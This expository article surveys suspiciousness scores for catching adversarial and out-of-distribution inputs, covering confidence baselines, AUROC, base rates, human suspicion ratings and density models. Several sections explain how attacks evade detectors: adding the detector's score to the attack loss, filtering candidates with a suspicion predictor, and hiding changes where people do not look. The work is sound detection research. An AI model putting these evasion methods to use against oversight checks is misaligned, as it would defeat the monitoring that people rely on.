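# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs by scoring how suspicious they are

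## What a suspiciousness score is and how its errors are counted

A suspiciousness score is a number computed for each input to a machine-learning model. A higher score means there is more reason to distrust the model's output for that input. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the system rejects the input or hands it to a person. Engineers use these scores to try to catch adversarial inputs, which someone has designed to make the model err, and out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data.

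Suspiciousness scores are needed because an ordinary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, always picks one of them, even when none fits. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces attempts to let classifiers abstain back to work that Chow and Hellman published in 1970. Neural networks made the problem more pressing because they often report high confidence in wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Researchers have since based scores on how improbable an input is under a model of normal data, how uncertain the classifier is, whether its answer flips when the input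 changes slightly, and the pattern of a user's earlier requests. Human judgement is another possible basis, though people and models may not flag the same inputs.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as truck, airplane and cat. A network that has learned to classify these photographs can be given a reject option, which uses a suspiciousness score s(x) for each input x and a chosen threshold τ. The system outputs the network's label if s(x) is at most τ and rejects the image otherwise. Many papers instead use a score that is higher for less suspicious inputs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), for example, accepts a prediction when a confidence score reaches the threshold. Multiplying the score and the threshold by −1 turns one rule into the other.

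Lowering τ makes the system reject more images, so it outputs fewer wrong labels but also rejects more images that the network would have labelled correctly. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between the reject rate and the error rate.

Designers also have to decide how much information from the classifier the score should use. A separate rejector uses only the input. It can be placed in front of any model, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that it cannot take into account where the classifier tends to fail, so engineers typically use it only to detect novel inputs. A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output or its inner workings. In an integrated design, one network learns both to classify and to reject.

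### Features, logits and softmax

Many scores use numbers from inside the network. Layer by layer, the network turns the pixels of an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. The final layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus an offset. The logits are z(x) = Wφ(x) + b, where the network learns the weights W and offsets b in training. One of the networks that Shin and Kim study has 768 features and 1,000 logits, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of animals and objects.

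The softmax function then converts logits to probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the powers are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The class with the largest probability becomes the label, and researchers usually call that probability the network's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline detector, in which low confidence marks an input as suspicious.

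The exponential function grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. Softmax also discards information, since logits of 105, 102 and 101 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1. Shin and Kim describe a further loss, in which the confidence around any given input responds to small changes in the features along only one direction. In their 768-feature network, that leaves 767 dimensions in which the features can drift, to a first approximation, without changing the confidence. A score computed directly from the features can detect some of that drift.

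### Adversarial, out-of-distribution and misclassified inputs

Three groups of input get mixed up in discussions of detection, and a score that does well on one may do badly on another.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. An attacker might take a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck that the network labels correctly and shift its pixels in a pattern computed to cause an error. The shifts are too small to notice, but the network may label the result a cat. A person still sees a truck, and "truck" is still one of the classes the network can output.

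An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data and need not be malicious. For example, SVHN, a collection of small colour pictures of house-number digits, is often used to test a network trained on CIFAR-10. None of CIFAR-10's ten labels is right for a picture of a 7.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's network also mislabelled 4.96% of the 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and its confidence on those mistakes averaged 80%. A photograph of a cat that the network labels a dog is neither adversarial nor OOD, because nobody tampered with it and it came from the same source as the training data.

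Not every OOD input causes an error, either. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and is then given an ape of a breed missing from its training data. The right answer is still "ape", and the classifier may well give it. A change that leaves the right label intact is called a covariate shift, while a change that introduces an unseen class, such as meerkats, is called a semantic shift.

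Confidence does not separate these cases cleanly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out that a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may label a dog "truck" with great confidence if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Networks are also unsure how to label many normal ImageNet photographs because they show several objects at once.

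Jaeger and colleagues object that OOD researchers evaluate their detectors on whether an input is an outlier, even when the stated purpose is to catch the classifier's mistakes. This evaluation counts a detector as correct when it accepts a normal image that the classifier gets wrong. The objection is fair if the aim is fewer wrong answers, but much less so if the aim is to notice an attacker or a new kind of data. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) show in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that a network can be better for one aim and worse for the other. They trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, an image augmentation technique. The CutMix network was better at recognising MNIST digits as out-of-distribution but worse at ranking its own mistakes below its correct answers. They propose using two scores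 with separate thresholds, one for whether the input belongs and one for whether to trust the label. Shin and Kim likewise report that feature-based OOD detectors consistently do worse than plain confidence at predicting ordinary errors.

Where adversarial examples belong in this scheme is debatable. Hendrickx and colleagues list them among the causes of novelty, along with broken sensors and gradual changes in the data. But an altered photograph of a truck may be closer, pixel for pixel, to a training photograph than any two training photographs are to each other. If the altered photograph is novel, simple distance between images would not reveal it.

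### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

An attacker with no limits could replace the truck with a photograph of a cat. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets each value move by about 3% of its range. If an attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is about 1.74.

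Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. Suppose a weighted sum of n pixel values has weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions add up and the sum grows by ε × m × n. With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, it grows by about 0.96. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about 0.02. This is why networks can tolerate a lot of random noise but still make errors when an attacker adds a much fainter, computed pattern.

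In a real network the attacker finds the right direction for each pixel from the gradient. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Training uses the same calculus: gradient descent changes the weights, step by step, to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to drive the loss up. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

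x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y the correct label, ∇ₓ J the gradient with respect to the pixels, and x′ the adversarial image. With ε = 0.1, the method made a network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images, whose pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels, so an alarm triggered only by low confidence would have missed most of these images.

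Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. After each step, the attacker projects the image back into the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Repeated small steps give better results than one large step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes this about a closely related method.

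Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, approach the search from the other end. They look for the smallest change that makes the network give a particular wrong label t, and use gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image. The second falls as class t gains on the other classes and stops falling once t leads by κ, so a large κ produces adversarial images that the network labels with high confidence. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by trial and error. To evade a detector as well, the attacker can change the loss so that it also falls as s(x′) falls. A single search then looks for an image that gets both the wrong label and a low score.

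### False alarms, misses and the area under the curve

Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 normal CIFAR-10 images and 8,000 of 10,000 SVHN images. Its false alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 5%. Its detection rate, the share of bad inputs that it flags, is 80%, and its miss rate is the remaining 20%.

For deliberate attacks, these rates are not enough, because an altered image that gets past the detector does no damage if the model still labels it correctly. The joint success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies and the detector fails to flag, at a stated false alarm rate. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system handles correctly under the worst change within the perturbation budget.

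Each threshold gives a false alarm rate and a detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random bad input scores as more suspicious than a random normal one. If three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two bad ones score 0.4 and 0.9, the bad input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every bad input scores higher than every normal one.

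Researchers can compute the AUROC without choosing a threshold, but two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a given false alarm rate. A detector that ranks 90% of the bad inputs above every normal input and the other 10% below them all has an AUROC of 0.9, and it can catch 90% of the bad inputs with no false alarms. A detector that ranks every bad input above 90% of the normal inputs and below the other 10% also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches nothing at any false alarm rate under 10%. A high AUROC on a fixed set of bad inputs is also weak evidence that a detector will catch attackers who adapt to it.

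The term "false positive" often means different things in the two literatures. In work on adversarial examples it usually means a false alarm. For example, Carlini and Wagner report that one kind of detector needed a 40% false positive rate to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, meaning that it flagged 40% of the natural images. Many OOD papers instead treat normal images as the "positive" class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as normal. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) and *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, both follow this convention. Their "FPR at 95% TPR", often shortened to FPR@95, is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate.

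OOD papers also differ in how they define FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the plain confidence baseline on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report 34.7% in one test, and Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% over several. The first number is the share of OOD images that the detector missed and the second is the share of normal images that it wrongly flagged, so their similarity is not evidence of replication. The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) calls OOD inputs positive but sets the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. Taken literally, that definition would make every detector's false positive rate 5%, so the reported figure must also be a miss rate.

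### When attacks are rare

Whether a 1% false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how common bad inputs are. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It flags 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs, which is 9,999. Of the 10,094 flagged inputs, 95 (0.94%) are attacks. A reviewer who spends one minute on each flagged input would need about 168 hours to check them all.

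In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). In the example, perfect detection would raise this share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Making half the flags real would require a false alarm rate of about 0.0095%, or roughly one normal input in 10,500. At the 5% false alarm rate customary in OOD papers, the detector would raise 49,995 false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

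### What the attacker knows

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on who attacks it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know:

- The unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists, and computes adversarial examples against the bare classifier.
- The partly informed attacker knows the detector's design and how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks that, and counts on transfer: an adversarial example that fools one network often fools another.
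- The fully informed attacker has every parameter of the classifier and the detector, and searches for an input that defeats both.

A non-adaptive attack takes no account of the detector, while an adaptive attack is designed to fool the model and the detector together. A white-box attacker knows all the parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers along similar lines. Research papers use the terms more loosely. For example, Carlini and Wagner call their partly informed attack "black-box" even though they give the attacker full access to the classifier when the classifier and the detector are separate models.

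Carlini and Wagner begin with the unaware attacker, because a detector that fails against this attacker will also fail against better-informed ones, who can use the same attack. By the same logic, a detector that withstands the fully informed attacker should withstand the other two, but only if the attack used in the test is strong. They found that attacks using the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

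## Asking people which inputs look suspicious

A suspicious input can be defined as one in which a person would notice something wrong. Much research on adversarial examples assumes this definition, since it usually justifies a small perturbation budget on the grounds that people will not see the change. Under this definition, the ideal suspiciousness score is the rating a human observer would give, and the next best is a model's prediction of that rating.

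### Which attackers need to fool people

Many attackers have no human observer to worry about. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attacks by what the attacker may submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need this and found no compelling example.
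- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker may change a given input in any way that leaves its content intact. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match might crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past a copyright filter.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person. For example, someone on a list of banned visitors might wear a disguise to pass face-recognition cameras while guards watch the entrance.
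- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload. A spam email has to contain its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

Whether an attacker's input must avoid looking suspicious to people depends on the attack. A disguised visitor has to get past the guards. Viewers of a pirated stream want it to get through, so they will put up with odd cropping. A thief is alone with a stolen phone, so nobody else is there to notice a suspicious input.

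Defences against invisible changes can fail badly when attackers make visible ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for MNIST digits, a network trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels and left the digit legible, the network misclassified every altered image. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle typically caused an error within about six tries. Anyone would notice these changes, so a human observer would have been a better detector than the network's defence.

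### Pixel distance and what people see

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that a small change in pixel values is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Suppose a CIFAR-sized image is black on the left and white on the right. Few people would notice if the boundary moved sideways by one pixel, but 32 pixels would flip between black and white, so the L-infinity distance would be 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance would be √96, or about 9.8. Turning a single pixel in the black half white gives an L2 distance of only √3, or about 1.73, but the white dot is easy to see. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255 gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.74, and is very hard to see.

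*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives similar examples, including that people barely notice slight rotations but do notice when a few important edges are removed. Researchers have often used pixel norms without checking them against human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that 27 of the 32 papers it surveyed used them, half of those because other papers had. Based on its own perception experiments, it cautions against all pixel norms and several proposed replacements.

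One automated replacement for human judges is LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it to limit how much an attacker may change an image, because nobody can efficiently compute the true perceptual distance. However, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that changes people cannot see often alter which of two images such a metric rates as more similar to a third. These metrics can therefore have the same weakness as the classifiers they are supposed to protect.

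Ratings from real people would not solve the problem either. If nobody can tell the altered truck image from the original, people will give both the same rating, and their AUROC on such attacks will be 0.5. People may also see nothing wrong with an out-of-distribution input. A photograph of a house number looks ordinary to someone who does not know which labels the classifier can give.

### How people rate altered sentences

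A reader who has the original text can see any edit an attacker makes, so the important question is whether someone who sees only the edited version suspects anything. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used four published attacks to alter short film reviews, with the aim of changing the output of a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that labels reviews as positive or negative.

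The workers gave 3,715 ratings on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They knew that a program had altered some of the sentences, and no worker saw two versions of the same review.

| Sentences | How the attack works | Classifier accuracy | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | 90.9% | 2.05 | 17% |
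| Alzantot | Swaps words for synonyms, and may change nearly all of them | 43.0% | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | Finds the words that most affect the answer and swaps them for synonyms | 16.0% | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi | Adds, deletes or swaps characters, like typing errors | 51.8% | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | Blanks out words and has BERT fill the gaps | 31.3% | 2.68 | 35% |

These people were poor at detecting altered sentences. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a flag, they caught 27% of the altered sentences and wrongly flagged 17% of the untouched ones. If any rating above 1 counts, they caught 71% but wrongly flagged 61%. Across all thresholds, the published counts give an AUROC of about 0.58. If 100 of a million inputs were attacks, only about one in 6,300 inputs rated 4 or 5 would be an attack.

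TextFooler lowered the classifier's accuracy the most, to 16%, but was also one of the attacks people found least suspicious. The difference in suspicion ratings between its sentences and unaltered ones fell just short of statistical significance.

People did better in two earlier yes-or-no surveys that Tonni and colleagues describe. In Morris and colleagues' survey (2020), judges picked out 69% of TextFooler's sentences. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey (2023), people judged 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals to be computer-altered. Tonni and colleagues suggest that their own results come close to that 60% if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion. Their comparison leaves out false alarms, which are about three times as common at that threshold as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey.

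Ordinary writing can look odd. Ten judges in the Morris survey split evenly over an unaltered review that called a film a "formula family tearjerker" told with a heavy Irish brogue. Raters also disagree. When three workers rated each of 315 sentences, they were unanimous on only 43.

People's suspicion also depends on what they expect. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The average rating of untouched sentences rose to 2.42, the same average that altered sentences had received without the warning. The ratings of altered sentences rose by less, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

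### Predicting suspicion, and writing to avoid it

Tonni and colleagues paid $0.13 per rating, so rating a million inputs once each would cost $130,000. A program that predicts the ratings would be far cheaper, and they built several. The best one averages the predictions of a BERT model, which reads the sentence, and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), which uses 322 numbers about the sentence. These numbers include word vectors, grammar scores, the outputs of adversarial-text detectors and a suspicion rating from GPT-4.

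On held-out sentences, the combined prediction had a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in them. The predictor might do worse in practice, because one of the 322 numbers it uses is the share of words that the attack changed, which a defender who sees only the submitted sentence would not know.

Standard scores for how closely a sentence matches its original had almost no correlation with how suspicious people found it (at most 0.14 in absolute value). GPT-4's ratings seemed more useful for detecting altered text than for predicting what people would suspect. Among models trained on ratings of only one type of sentence, the one trained on unaltered sentences performed best overall. This suggests that much of people's suspicion is a reaction to unusual writing in general rather than to traces of an attack.

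Tonni and colleagues then used their predictor to improve the TextFooler attack by adding a rule that rejects any candidate sentence with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. Of 61 TextFooler sentences that had scored above that threshold, the modified attack found less suspicious versions of 42 (69%, although the article prints 80.3%). The researchers dropped versions whose predicted scores were implausibly low compared with the original review's, which left 23 pairs.

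Five workers then chose the sentence in each pair that seemed human-written. The majority chose the new version in 18 of the 23 pairs. In a separate survey, the mean rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26, a drop about as large as the original gap between altered and untouched sentences.

The sample is small and covers only English film reviews, with attacks that change characters or single words. Attackers who use language models to write fluent malicious prompts need no such edits. Still, even this inaccurate predictor was good enough to help the attacker. The modified attack needed only the predictor's score for each candidate, not knowledge of how the predictor worked. Anyone who publishes a suspiciousness score, or lets outsiders query it, gives attackers the same opportunity. The rule did limit the attack, which found no less suspicious version for 19 of the 61 sentences. Gilmer and colleagues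 see adversarial examples in general as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

### Hiding changes where people do not look

In images, an attacker can put the largest changes where people pay least attention. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, divide each image into a foreground, which draws the eye, and a background. They give the attacker a small budget for the first and a large one for the second. The attacker looks for a change δ that maximises

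J(x + δ, y) + λ · S(x + δ), subject to ‖δ_F‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖δ_B‖ ≤ ε_B.

J is the classifier's loss, as in the fast gradient sign method, and δ_F and δ_B are the parts of the change that fall on the foreground and background. S is the share of a viewer's gaze predicted to land on the foreground by DeepGaze II, a model of where people look. The suspiciousness score is 1 − S, the predicted share that lands on the background. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping gaze off the background. The search works like projected gradient descent, except that each step projects the two parts of the change separately.

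Tong and colleagues tested the attack on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with L2 budgets of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. If each region covers half the image and the attacker spreads the change evenly, colour values move by about 0.7% of their range in the foreground and 7% in the background. The attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained to resist ordinary attacks with an L2 budget of 2 to below 10%. Increasing λ moderately made the background less conspicuous without weakening the attack much. Training on the new attack instead of ordinary ones raised accuracy against it by up to 40 percentage points, though the test set had only 100 images.

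This is good evidence that defences against small, uniform changes miss larger changes in the background, but weaker evidence that people would find the images unsuspicious, because Tong and colleagues asked no human raters. They measured success with the same gaze model they used to optimise the attack, which probably inflates the result. A viewer could also look mostly at the bird in a photograph and still find the speckled sky behind it strange.

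### The bird-or-bicycle contest

People can often say what an image shows even when they cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that asked human judges only what an image shows. Attackers could submit any image, without a perturbation budget or a requirement that it look natural, as long as every judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle.

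The defender's model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The defender could choose any rule for when it abstained, including any suspiciousness score, and it could abstain on every adversarial image. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the contest rules capped abstentions at 20% of a private set of ordinary images and required models to label all the rest correctly. Attackers would have the model's code and parameters, and a single confident mistake would break the defence. The first defence to go unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

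A warm-up with a fixed set of attacks came first. According to the project page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an ordinary network that scored 100% on clean images scored only 1.6% and 4% on two of the attacks. By January 2019 an entry based on a training method called TRADES had scored at least 95% on every attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the method, shows some images altered by an attack on a similar model. Bicycles take on obvious features of birds in these images, and birds take on obvious features of bicycles, so attacks on a more robust model may tend to make changes that people can see.

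In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model, with code published by DeepMind, that scored 100% on every warm-up attack. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were checking the result and preparing to launch the full contest. The full contest does not appear to have opened. In October 2024 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no changes to the project's code since September 2020. Brown and colleagues had expected some entries to do well on the warm-up's fixed attacks but fail against others. The full contest would have let attackers design new images for each model.

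## Scoring images by how probable a generative model finds them

People are slow and expensive judges of suspicious inputs. A statistical model can instead learn what normal inputs look like and flag improbable ones. An engineer fits a probability model p(x) to normal data and scores each input's suspiciousness as s(x) = −log p(x). Bishop suggested this for neural networks in 1994. Where p(x) is low, the classifier was trained on few similar examples, so we have little reason to trust its answer.

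The score is also practical because fitting p(x) requires no labels or examples of attacks, and the score doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, which is often misplaced. Models of p(x) are called generative because most can also produce new samples. In the late 2010s they became good enough at producing images for researchers to test Bishop's idea on photographs, where it failed in a way few had expected.

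### Bits per dimension and the change-of-variables formula

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the probability of any exact image is tiny. Researchers therefore report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values, so a lower figure means a more probable image. A model that treated every possible image as equally likely would give 8 bits per dimension. Multiplying bits per dimension by the number of values gives the file size an ideal compressor built on the model would achieve. An image at 3.464 bits per dimension would need 3.464 × 3,072, or about 10,641 bits.

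Glow, which Kingma and Dhariwal introduced in 2018, belongs to a family of models called normalizing flows. It uses an invertible function f to turn an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f so that the lists for normal images look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

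log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how probable z is under the bell curve. The second measures how much f stretches space around x. Suppose, in one dimension, that x is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and f doubles it, so that z is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density of z is 1 and the stretching factor is 2, so the density of x is 1 × 2 = 2. A density of 2 over an interval of length 0.5 gives a total probability of 1, as required.

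Glow keeps the second term easy to compute by building f from simple layers. A typical layer splits the values into two groups, leaves one group unchanged, and feeds it to a small network that outputs a scale and a shift for each value in the other. The layer is exactly invertible, and its contribution to the second term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

### House numbers that look more normal than the training photographs

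In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN house numbers. They also trained it on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
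| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

In both pairs, the model assigns higher probability to images from the dataset it was not trained on. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image, so a detector that rejects improbable inputs would reject photographs of trucks and cats before house numbers. The whole distribution of SVHN values is shifted toward higher probability, so a few outliers do not explain the difference in averages. Glow models trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN a higher probability than the kind of images they were trained on. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher probability than house numbers.

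Other kinds of model behaved the same way. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities together. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code, reconstructs it, and yields an approximate probability. Both gave higher probabilities to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and to MNIST than to FashionMNIST. Averaging five Glow models did not help. Stopping training early would not help either, because SVHN scored higher throughout training. The most probable inputs were images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

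Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the second term of the formula caused the effect. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term, as they should, but much higher on the second. However, the effect persisted in a version of Glow whose stretching factor is the same for every image.

For that restricted version they derived an approximate explanation. They expanded log p(x) to second order around an average image, on the assumption that the two collections have the same average, and obtained

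average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ².

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, summed over all positions. σ² is the variance of the bell curve. The α's depend on the learned weights, but they are squared, so no choice of weights can reverse the sign. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variation. The explanation also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey makes it more probable under the model. However, it is a local approximation for one restricted model and does not show why PixelCNNs and VAEs also fail.

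### High density and typical inputs

Part of the explanation is that a density has to be multiplied by a volume to give a probability, and volumes behave counterintuitively in high dimensions.

In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. The squared distance of a random point is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so a typical point lies about √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre. The log density at the centre is therefore 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical point (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Yet fewer than one random point in a trillion falls within a distance of 50 from the centre, because there is so little space that close to it.

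This led Nalisnick's group to a different test. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point out that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, although it gives house numbers a higher density. They propose checking whether inputs belong to the typical set, which contains the sequences x₁, …, x_N that satisfy

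| −(1/N) · log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε.

H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. For the normal distribution above, the typical set is a thin shell of radius about 55 that excludes the centre.

The test takes a batch of one or more inputs and computes the distance between their average −log p(x) and the average over the training data. It flags the batch if this distance is too large, whether the inputs are too probable or too improbable. The designer sets the threshold by drawing many random batches of the same size from normal data held out of training and finding the distance that 99% of them stay within. With Glow, CIFAR-10 training images average 3.386 bits per dimension, so a large batch of SVHN images would be about 1.0 away from that average and a large batch of new CIFAR-10 images only about 0.08 away.

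The test caught foreign data in several of the cases where plain density had failed, but Nalisnick and colleagues also report that results for the same pair of data sets varied drastically between kinds of model. The test also misses foreign inputs whose probabilities match those of normal data. The model rates house numbers as more probable than normal data, and noise lowers an image's probability, so an attacker could presumably add a little noise to a house number until its probability matched that of normal data.

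*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) supports the view that density can mislead even when the model is not badly wrong. Even a plain multivariate Gaussian reproduces the failures. A generalised typicality test worked well on the usual benchmarks, but the paper also found that a simple test of how pixel values correlate can often separate the normal and foreign images in them. A detector may therefore do well on these benchmarks without recognising anything the images show.

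Li and colleagues doubt that typicality has a single meaning. A point at the centre of the normal distribution is highly atypical in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which should be close to 0. Points on the shell can have an atypical average. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection using BiGAN and MDL* (2022), Morningstar and colleagues responded to the limits of a single statistic by combining several in 2021, but a designer still has to choose which ones.

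### The same data in different units

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more general objection. They argue that an outlier should remain an outlier when the same data is described in a different way that loses no information, but a point with low density under one description can have high density under another.

For example, if the side lengths of some squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every side length has density 1. If we describe the same squares by their area a, the density is 1/(2√a), which is 5 for a square of side 0.1 and about 0.56 for a square of side 0.9. Large squares now have a lower density than small ones simply because we measured area instead of side length.

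Le Lan and Dinh prove how far this can go:

- An invertible transformation can make the density uniform, so that every input gets the same score. The typicality test then accepts everything.
- For nearly any ranking of the inputs, there is an invertible transformation under which density produces that ranking, and it needs to alter only one coordinate.
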